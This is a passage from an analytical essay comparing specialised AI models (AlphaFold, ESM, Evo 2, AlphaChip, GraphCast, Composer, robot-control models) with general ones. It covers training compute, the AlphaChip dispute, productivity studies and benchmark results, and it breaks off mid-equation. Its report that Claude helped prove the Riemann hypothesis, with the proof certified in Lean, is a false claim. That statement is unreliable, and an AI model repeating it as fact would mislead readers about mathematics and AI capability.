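
Most real specialised models are even smaller than the 5-billion-parameter ones in Drexler's example. The best records are for biology, where Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI has training compute figures for only a small subset of them, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. According to *Orchestrating Intelligence*, the strongest models for vision and speech recognition have about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and those for controlling robots have 100 million or fewer.

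### Twelve specialised systems

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. For models that read sequences, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens is usually close enough. For example, *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* reports that Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA), so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

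For other models, the usual method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about 11 days. Those cores could do at most 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, and training typically achieves about a third of the maximum, which gives an estimate of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The table uses the same one-third assumption for AlphaFold 3 (256 graphics chips for 20 days), the weather model GraphCast (32 Google chips for four weeks) and Google's chip-layout system AlphaChip (20 graphics chips for two days).

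Developers have published compute figures for the ESM family of protein models, which now belongs to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation. Biohub's *ESM3* reports over 10^24 FLOP for that model. Its 2026 successor consists of ESMC, a base model trained on protein sequences, and ESMFold2, a structure model. Biohub's *ESMC 600M* lists 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version of ESMC, and Biohub's *ESMC 6B* says ESMFold2 was trained on top of that version.

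| System | Year | Task | Its own training (FLOP) | Base model (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 2021 | Placing memory blocks on a chip | 2 × 10^19 | none | Estimate from hardware |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Protein structures | 2.5 × 10^21 | none | Estimate from hardware |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 2021 | Writing code | 7 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 | Estimate from formula |
| GraphCast | 2023 | Weather forecasts | 7 × 10^21 | none | Estimate from hardware |
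| GNoME | 2023 | Finding new crystals | unknown | none | – |
| ChipNeMo, 70 billion parameters | 2023 | Helping chip engineers | 10^22 | 8 × 10^23 | Estimate from formula |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | Structures of proteins with other molecules | 5 × 10^22 | none | Estimate from hardware |
| ESM3 | 2024 | Generating proteins | over 10^24 | none | Biohub |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 2024 | Writing code | 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Estimate from formula |
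| Evo 2 | 2025 | Reading and writing DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | none | Estimate from formula |
| ESMFold2 | 2026 | Protein structures and design | unknown | 2.4 × 10^23 | Biohub |
| Composer 2 | 2026 | Writing code | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | Rough estimate |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and some by more. Epoch AI allows a factor of three even for the figures it labels "confident", and a factor of 30 for those it labels "speculative". The figures also leave out failed experiments and earlier versions.

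The column for base models matters most for coding and chip engineering, because Codex started from a version of GPT-3 and ChipNeMo from Meta's Llama 2. ChipNeMo's own training accounts for only about 1% of the total compute, so counting that alone would understate the total by a factor of almost a hundred. By contrast, a laboratory with the right data could have trained AlphaFold 2 using 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP and no other model.

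Specialisation isn't always a small share of a model's training compute. It accounts for about a quarter in Qwen2.5-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, started from Kimi K2.5, an open general model. Cursor's Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base, which would mean Cursor used three times as much compute to specialise the model as had gone into the base.

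### How far below general models?

In 2023 the largest biology model was xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that it used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3. GPT-4, released the same year, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database. That is about 35 times as much, but the estimate of GPT-4's compute is uncertain and the ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 73. The gap was similar in 2024, when Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used up to 38 times as much compute as ESM3.

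The gap widened abruptly in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. The database lists it at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 200 times the figure for Evo 2, released the same month.

General models haven't all kept growing like this. Kaplan gives an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models, which is less than a quarter of the estimate for Grok-3 and less than 50 times the figure for Evo 2. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this limit covers the later stages of training as well as pre-training. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on that post, notes that "most" allows exceptions and guesses that the strongest Claude models used more. Epoch AI's estimate that the largest biology runs are about two orders of magnitude below frontier runs is a reasonable summary for late 2026.

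In early 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of biology models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over six years, about as fast as that of language models. A year later, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that most of this growth had come between 2017 and 2021 and that growth had since slowed. The slowdown didn't show in the earlier estimate because it used a single trend line for the whole period.

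Epoch AI also fitted separate trends to two kinds of protein model. Since the slowdown, compute has grown 3.7 times a year for the largest models trained on sequences, like ESM, and 2.2 times a year for models that predict one property, like AlphaFold. Compute for the largest general training runs grew about 3.6 times a year, so sequence models kept pace while models like AlphaFold fell behind by another factor of ten about every five years. But the data are sparse, and the plausible range for models like AlphaFold runs from 1.1 to 7.4 times a year. The central estimate for these models almost doubles if the analysis includes the top ten models at each date instead of the top four.

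The newest models don't clearly continue either trend. ESMC used less than a quarter as much compute as ESM3, although Biohub released ESMC two years later.

### Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of amino acids, along with similar sequences from other species, and outputs the position of each atom. The other sequences help because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together during evolution, so parts that often mutate together are probably close in the folded shape, as Latent Space's *ESM* explains. This works less well for antibodies, which mutate too quickly to show this pattern.

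ESMC learns in a simpler way, by filling in amino acids that have been hidden in a protein sequence. To do this well, it has to learn some of the rules that proteins follow. ESMFold2 then uses what ESMC has learned to predict the protein's three-dimensional structure.

Finding a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold 2 often predicts one in minutes. The best evidence of an effect on output comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, which found in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures to public databases. Some of that difference may exist because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner. Still, the model seems to have increased the number of experiments rather than replaced them, perhaps because a predicted structure makes laboratory data easier to interpret.

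Designing new proteins is harder than predicting the shapes of existing ones. Biohub (2026) used ESMFold2 to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for five targets in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days. When researchers made the designs in the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the small binders and 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs attached to their targets. Binders for one target, PD-L1, also restored immune-cell signalling in laboratory tests, as some approved cancer drugs do.

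These success rates are high enough that a laboratory testing ten small designs could expect about four to nine of them to work. Biohub says a preclinical candidate typically takes three to four years to develop. ESMFold2 speeds up only the first search in that process, and developers still have to check that the protein is stable, safe in animals and possible to manufacture.

Clinical trials and approval are the longest delay in developing a drug. The industry group BIO found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval, and that only 7.9% of drugs entering trials succeeded. A better binder might raise that percentage, but many drugs fail because their target turns out not to matter much for the disease, which a model of protein structures can do little to prevent.

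Models of DNA are at an earlier stage. In bacteria, genes with related functions tend to sit next to each other. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* used this to design genes with Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. The researchers gave the model DNA from around a gene of the kind they wanted, and it generated a new gene to fit. Some of the new genes worked in the laboratory, though they bore little resemblance to known genes. This gives biologists new parts to experiment with, but nobody has measured how much time or money it saves.

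### Chip design and the dispute over AlphaChip

A modern chip contains large blocks of memory, called macros, and millions of logic cells. Before a factory makes the chip, engineers have to decide where each part goes. A good layout keeps the wires short and avoids crowding, so the chip runs faster and uses less power.

Google's system takes a list of a chip's components and their connections, and places the macros one at a time. Conventional software then fills in the logic cells, and the system receives a reward based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded the layout is. Google first trained it on 20 blocks from its own AI chips so that it wouldn't start each new layout from scratch. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those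 of human experts, a job that took people months.

Other researchers doubted that the method was better than older ones. A Google team led by Satrajit Chatterjee compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout, keeps most improvements and accepts some worse layouts early on to avoid getting stuck. The team concluded that simulated annealing did at least as well. Google declined to publish the study, saying it didn't meet the company's standards.

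In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts of Google's method and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool generally did better. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-software company Synopsys, wrote in *The False Dawn* (2024) that Google's method had used starting positions from a commercial tool, which might have given it a hidden advantage.

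The Google researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that Cheng and colleagues hadn't trained the system on earlier chips, which is like testing AlphaFold without showing it any proteins. They also objected that the tests used far less computing power, stopped training too early and relied on older kinds of chip. They reported that removing the starting positions made no difference to the results.

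Kahng's group replied that Google's public documentation had described training from scratch as giving results comparable to or better than those in the original paper. *Nature*, which had published that paper, investigated and left it in place with an addendum. But Kahng has since retracted his enthusiastic 2021 commentary, which *Nature* had also published.

Google's critics have the better public evidence, because anyone can rerun their tests, but Google has the better practical evidence, having used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips. It reports that AlphaChip's layouts needed 3.2% less wire than its engineers' layouts in one generation, 4.5% less in the next and 6.2% less in the one after. These reductions are useful, but they don't settle the dispute, because they are measured against people's layouts rather than those produced by simulated annealing. Still, the system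 is unlikely to be useless, as Google would have little reason to keep using a tool that made its chips worse.

Either way, layout is only one step of a project that usually takes years. Engineers also have to verify that the design does what it should, and many projects have problems at this stage. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of custom chip projects produced a working chip at the first attempt, down from 24% two years earlier. Each further attempt adds months of waiting for the factory.

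The chip company Nvidia built ChipNeMo to help with chip design by answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for design software and summarising bug reports. Nvidia made it by training Llama 2 further on about 24 billion tokens of the company's own documents and code, which no outside company could have collected. The published results are test scores on these three tasks, so they don't show whether ChipNeMo helped Nvidia finish chips any sooner.

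### Coding models

A coding model writes or changes a program, given a description of what the program should do and usually some existing code. OpenAI made Codex by training versions of GPT-3 further on public code. The 12-billion-parameter version solved 29% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none of them.

Codex powered the first versions of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, so early studies of Copilot are some of the best evidence about a specialised model in practical use. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished in 56% less time. The task strongly favoured Copilot because it was short, common and done from scratch.

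Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Three companies gave Copilot to a random selection of nearly 5,000 developers in total. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the true figure could be under 10% or over 40%.

Experienced programmers who know their project well may gain less. In early 2025, METR had 16 of them do 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Most of the tools already ran on general models by then, and those models have improved a lot since. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and saw signs of a speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

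More recent figures are mostly informed guesses. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. It estimates that AI made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of AI research, and faster coding doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week on thousands of chips. The post predates Anthropic's Mythos models, so both estimates are probably too low for late 2026.

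In ordinary software companies, work tends to pile up at code review. Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, found in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes, but that reviewing a change took 91% longer. Its data showed no clear improvement for companies as a whole. AI can also review code, so this obstacle may not last as long as those in drug trials and chip factories.

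Some of a coding model's gains come from the general training that preceded its specialised training. When Codex suggests a sensible name for a function or interprets a comment in English, it uses what GPT-3 had already learned. AlphaFold 2's results, by contrast, all come from its own small training run and the data that went into it.

Much of a model's ability can also come from training after the base model is built. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. On Anthropic's index of overall ability, they scored 130, 133 and 140. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which coding companies like Cursor also rely on heavily.

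### Data or money?

A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI. That is a lot for universities, which produce most of the biology models, but very little for a large AI company. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about a thousand runs of that size.

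Money clearly has some effect on how much compute specialised models use. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that the first version of Evo had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion nucleotides, which works out at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Evo 2 used over 170 times as much about a year later, with help from Nvidia. Since the field's models can grow that fast when someone pays for it, the field isn't up against a technical limit on compute.

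Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data hold biology back more than compute does, and the history of AlphaFold supports this. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, had about 170,000 entries when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The archive's US branch estimates that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average, so the collection would cost around $17 billion to replace. At the compute price Cotra gives for AlphaStar, AlphaFold 2's final training run would have cost about $25,000. DeepMind could have afforded a run a thousand times as large, but it could not have bought a thousand times as many structures. The archive grew by only 6.5% between 2022 and 2023.

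Sequences are much more plentiful. Epoch AI counted about 7 billion protein sequences in public databases, ten times as many as any model had used by early 2024. Biohub has since trained ESMC on 2.8 billion sequences. By the usual formula, the largest ESMC model processed about 6.6 trillion amino acids in training. If an average sequence has about 250 amino acids, the model went through its data roughly nine times, so even this supply is limited. Latent Space notes that ESMC also learned partly from AlphaFold 2's output, so it depends indirectly on the same expensive experiments.

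The supply of weather data is also limited. GraphCast learned from 39 years of records, and nobody can go back and collect more detailed ones for 1979. It was still more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, compared with about an hour on a supercomputer for the conventional one. But GraphCast depends on conventional weather models, which meteorologists use to turn scattered observations into the complete maps it takes as input.

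In materials science, researchers can produce some of the training data themselves by running simulations. DeepMind's GNoME predicts whether a crystal would be stable. A slower physical simulation then checks the promising candidates, and the results become new training data. This process suggested 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 looked especially stable. Much of the computing went into the simulations, so the training compute would understate the total compute GNoME used. When DeepMind published its results in 2023, other laboratories had already independently made 736 of the crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the rest and found little that was both new and useful. Simulations can supply more data about stability, but not about whether anyone can make a material or would want to use it.

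Of these fields, code is the one where spending most easily produces more training data. A computer can test programs automatically, so a model can be trained on millions of problems without a laboratory or an expert to mark each attempt. That may be why the largest training figure in the table is for a coding model. If so, specialised models will use large amounts of compute mainly in fields where answers are easy to check, and will stay small where each new piece of data requires an experiment.

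## Do specialised models still beat general ones?

A specialised model usually beats the general model its developers started from. Beating the best general model on the market is harder, and staying ahead when the next one comes out is harder still. General models have caught up in programming and mathematics, and in late 2026 they took the lead in robot-control benchmarks. Specialised models are still cheaper and faster, and they do well where the useful data is private or where the developers of general models have had little reason to compete.

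### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest where school students write programs to solve six hard problems, worth 100 points each. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its general model o1 built for the event. OpenAI first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems. It then split each contest problem into the subtasks that judges mark separately, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups with a scoring system tuned on earlier contests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants.

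o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156, so the selection procedure helped. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, with a much cruder procedure. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. That scored 395.64, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In training, o3 had picked up some of the tricks that engineers had built for o1-ioi by hand. For example, it would write a slow, simple program to check the answers of a fast, complicated one.

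Ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, separate the effects more clearly. Extra training on code raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214, so specialisation added 541 points in total. The next general model, o3, reached 2,724, which is 1,051 points above the original o1. General progress therefore soon overtook specialisation, but o3 also used much more training compute, so the comparison doesn't show that specialising o1 was wasted effort.

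A team at Nvidia has since had more success. They adapted two of the company's general Nemotron models using 22,000 past contest problems (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). A system they built for the 2026 olympiad scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. The run was unofficial, but the system worked under the same time limits and internet restrictions as the students.

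The team also compared its adapted models with general ones on older problems, allowing each model one attempt per problem. The table includes results for the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of contest problems.

| Model | Type | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | General | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
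| Nemotron Nano-CC | Adapted for contests | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron Ultra | General | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Nemotron Ultra-CC | Adapted for contests | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 56.8% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | General | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Both adapted models beat the models they started from, but two general models from other companies beat both of them on every test. Specialising helped the small model, Nano, far more than the large one, Ultra. On the olympiad problems, Nano gained 27 percentage points and Ultra gained five. Nano learned mainly from solutions written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, another general model, so its success depended on someone first training a good general model.

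Much of the olympiad score came from repeated attempts. In each of five rounds, the method writes up to 200 programs, submits ten different ones, and uses the judges' scores to guide the next round. This raised Ultra-CC to 502 points on the 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3. General models can benefit from such methods too. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier method reached gold on the same problems using gpt-oss-120b, a general model, without special training. A fair test of whether specialised weights help would give GLM 5.2 the same five rounds.

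### Everyday coding

OpenAI has stopped making separate coding models. The last was GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. A month later the company released GPT-5.4, a general model that incorporated its coding abilities. In April, Romain Huet of OpenAI confirmed that there was "no separate coding line anymore" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

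The merger had little effect on coding performance. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on problems from real software projects, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex 56.8%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The specialised model led on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by 77.3% to 75.1%. On GDPval, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, the general model matched or beat human professionals in 83% of comparisons, and the coding model did so in 71%. Programmers also have to read specifications, search the web and fill in spreadsheets, so a model that does all of this is more useful to them than one that scores two points higher on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI also said it merged the models so that customers would have fewer to choose between.

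Cursor still trains its own Composer models, and compares them with general ones on tasks from its users' real sessions. In July 2026 Cursor listed these scores, among others:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Opus 4.8, highest setting | 63.8% | $7.59 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high setting | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5, highest setting | 72.9% | $18.02 |

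Composer 2.5 was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 for an eighth of the price. Fable 5 was clearly better than both, but cost 33 times as much as Composer. If we treat the scores as chances of success, a customer who chooses Fable over Composer pays $17.47 more per task for a chance of success that is 9.7 percentage points higher. That is worth it only if a finished task is worth more than about $180, or perhaps two hours of a programmer's time. Customers who can easily tell when an attempt has failed could try Composer first and use Fable only for the failures, at an average cost of about $7.

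Cursor designed this test and presumably trains its models for the kind of work its users do, so other companies might see a smaller advantage. Stronger general models have also come out since July. Still, Composer's advantage was in price rather than quality, and it was large enough that it could remain even if the test was fairly biased in Composer's favour.

### Mathematics, chemistry and biology

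In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised mathematics systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. At the 2025 Olympiad, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of the six problems in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. Google DeepMind had given it extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of worked solutions. A specialised prover from the start-up Harmonic also solved five of the 2025 problems, so neither approach was clearly better at that point.

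General models then moved on to research. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof shows that a general model can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, though we don't know how a specialised prover would have done with the same guidance.

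Language models can work on chemistry problems because chemists can write a molecule as a short string of characters. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on about 640,000 chemistry problems. It reported that this model, ether0, was better at designing molecules than the leading general models. Those general models are now several generations old, and given what happened in programming, ether0's lead may not have lasted.

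In biology, general and specialised models mostly do different work. Researchers use language models to read papers and programs like AlphaFold to predict protein structures. This is evidence that specialised models are still useful, but we can't infer from it whether a general model could learn to do the same job.

### Robots

Specialists seemed safer in robotics, because a robot needs precise movements rather than sentences. The usual design is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google researchers made the first one in 2023 by further training a general model on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). These robot models, like most coding models, are therefore specialists built on a general base.

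Google DeepMind's newest model of this type is Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced in November as the company's most capable (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the previous model could do neither, according to Zhidongxi's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 brackets a day would get about 40 wrong. A second Gemini model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Song (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that the robot's maker trained the model for a few more weeks beforehand, and that the model lost little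 performance on the real line. The company hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how long each one took.

General models arrived suddenly in robot control. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a pre-trained controller. Then in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper. Williams reports that it briefly took first place on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5.

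*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 language models held the top two places in an index that combines many robot benchmarks. Playground, which evaluates robot models, measures progress by the odds that one model outscores another on the same benchmark. For two years, the odds of the best model beating π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra now outscores π0 at odds of about 100 to 1. Dedicated robot models are still improving at the earlier rate.

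Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives a better idea of what general models can and can't do. The company, which tests AI models, put them in charge of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

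This 61% is not comparable to Google DeepMind's 96%. Google DeepMind's robot did one task in a real factory after weeks of training for it. Astra did ten very different tasks in simulation after a few minutes or hours of practice. The factory result is better evidence of what a manufacturer could use today, while the simulation result is better evidence of how quickly a general model might learn a new job.

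General models have also improved at controlling real robots. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%, according to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, which no AI had managed on this test before. Other models had failed the T-shirt task 143 times.

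Their main weaknesses are speed and cost. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, and that it is far too large to run on board a robot. On one set of very hard real-world tasks, the top language model completes one in ten, and Playground estimates that each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. If progress since September continued for a year, the top model would complete nine in ten, and each success would take about three minutes and cost about $12. That is a long way to extrapolate from less than three months of data, and $12 would still be far too much to pay for sorting brackets.

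### Price, speed and private data

Even simple robot work can be expensive with a general model. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on picking out the right object. The model succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5. At that rate, a warehouse would pay about $5,000 a day for one robot to make 1,000 picks.

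A large model can be too slow for a task even when money isn't a problem. A robot that pours coffee has to recognise the moment to stop, and a slightly more accurate answer is useless if it comes after the cup has overflowed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its specialised model finds such moments with 91.3% accuracy, close to that of much larger models, and runs four times as fast.

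*هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a *Financial Times* column by Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), describes how the legal AI company Harvey adapted Kimi 2.6, a cheap Chinese general model, by having it attempt legal tasks, discarding the wrong answers and training it on the right ones. Its performance improved by almost 40%, to the level of the best general models, at one-eleventh of the cost. But a few days before Harvey published its results, Anthropic had released a new version of Opus, which retook the lead. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor say this happens often, and that claims to match the frontier have usually meant matching its previous generation.

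They are more optimistic about a specialised model at Bridgewater, an investment company. Bridgewater first asked its experts to write instructions for general models, but accuracy stalled below 80%. It then worked with the AI company Thinking Machines to train an open Chinese model on how its investors approach each problem. The trained model was right 85% of the time, made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best general models and cost one-fourteenth as much. Experts often can't put everything they know into words, which may be why training worked better than instructions.

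Bridgewater's lead may last longer than Harvey's because competitors can't get its data. The lead could still shrink, because AI companies are hiring professionals to supply similar expertise for their own training data, and a good enough general model might infer much of what Bridgewater's investors know. General models have also improved a lot in the few months since the result.

Price advantages can disappear quickly too. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a general model, is as capable as GPT-6 Astra for about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI released the two models eleven weeks apart. A specialised model that cost one-eleventh as much as GPT-6 Astra would cost about 60% as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, and many companies wouldn't bother to maintain it for that saving. Its owner could adapt a newer, cheaper base model, but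 would have to keep doing so.

Falling prices won't eliminate the demand for cheap models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) points out that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A company with such a task will look for something cheaper, but that could just as well be a small general model as a specialised one.

### Which specialists last?

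General models went from mostly failing to leading the robotics benchmarks within a year, even though a robot's camera images aren't language and its movements are numbers. This is evidence against expecting specialised models to last longest where the data isn't language or the answers are numbers. A gripper's position and rotation take only a handful of numbers, which a language model can write down or calculate with a short program.

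The number of values a model has to output seems to matter more. The weather model GraphCast predicts 227 values at each of about a million points around the world for every six-hour step. A ten-day forecast has 40 steps, or about 9.4 billion values. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, so even at one token per value, writing out one forecast would cost about $380,000. At 100 tokens a second, it would take three years, whereas GraphCast takes less than a minute. A general model could help meteorologists by writing a better weather program, but it won't replace that program by generating forecasts as text.

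This reasoning doesn't apply to AlphaFold. A protein with 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, or about 7,200 coordinates. Writing them out would cost about 30 cents at the same price, so output cost wouldn't stop a general model that could work out the right coordinates. The experimental structures AlphaFold learned from are public, and a large AI company could train a general model on them. But the company has little reason to, because its model can already run AlphaFold, which is cheap and works well.

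Specialised models therefore survive for different reasons. GraphCast is safe because its task requires an enormous amount of calculation, and AlphaFold is safe because there is little to gain from replacing it. Bridgewater's model relies on data nobody else has, while Composer survives because it is cheap. GraphCast and AlphaFold could last for many years, but Composer is much less secure because general models are getting cheaper too.

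### One general ability?

If a single ability determined how well models did at everything, specialised models would have little future, because raising that ability would improve a general model in every field. Benchmark scores offer some support for the existence of such an ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means that they rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

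Epoch AI also analysed the scores with principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first sum captures about half of the variation. Every benchmark, from graduate science questions to repairing software, has a positive weight in it, so it looks like general ability. The second sum is much weaker and hard to distinguish from chance. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers are all versions of Claude.

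Such a strong first component has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but the scores rise together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

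A simple example shows how separate abilities can produce high correlations. Suppose a model's scores in law and chemistry both depend on when it came out, plus an independent amount for how much its developer worked on each subject. If release dates contribute a variance of σ² to each score and developers' priorities contribute τ², then

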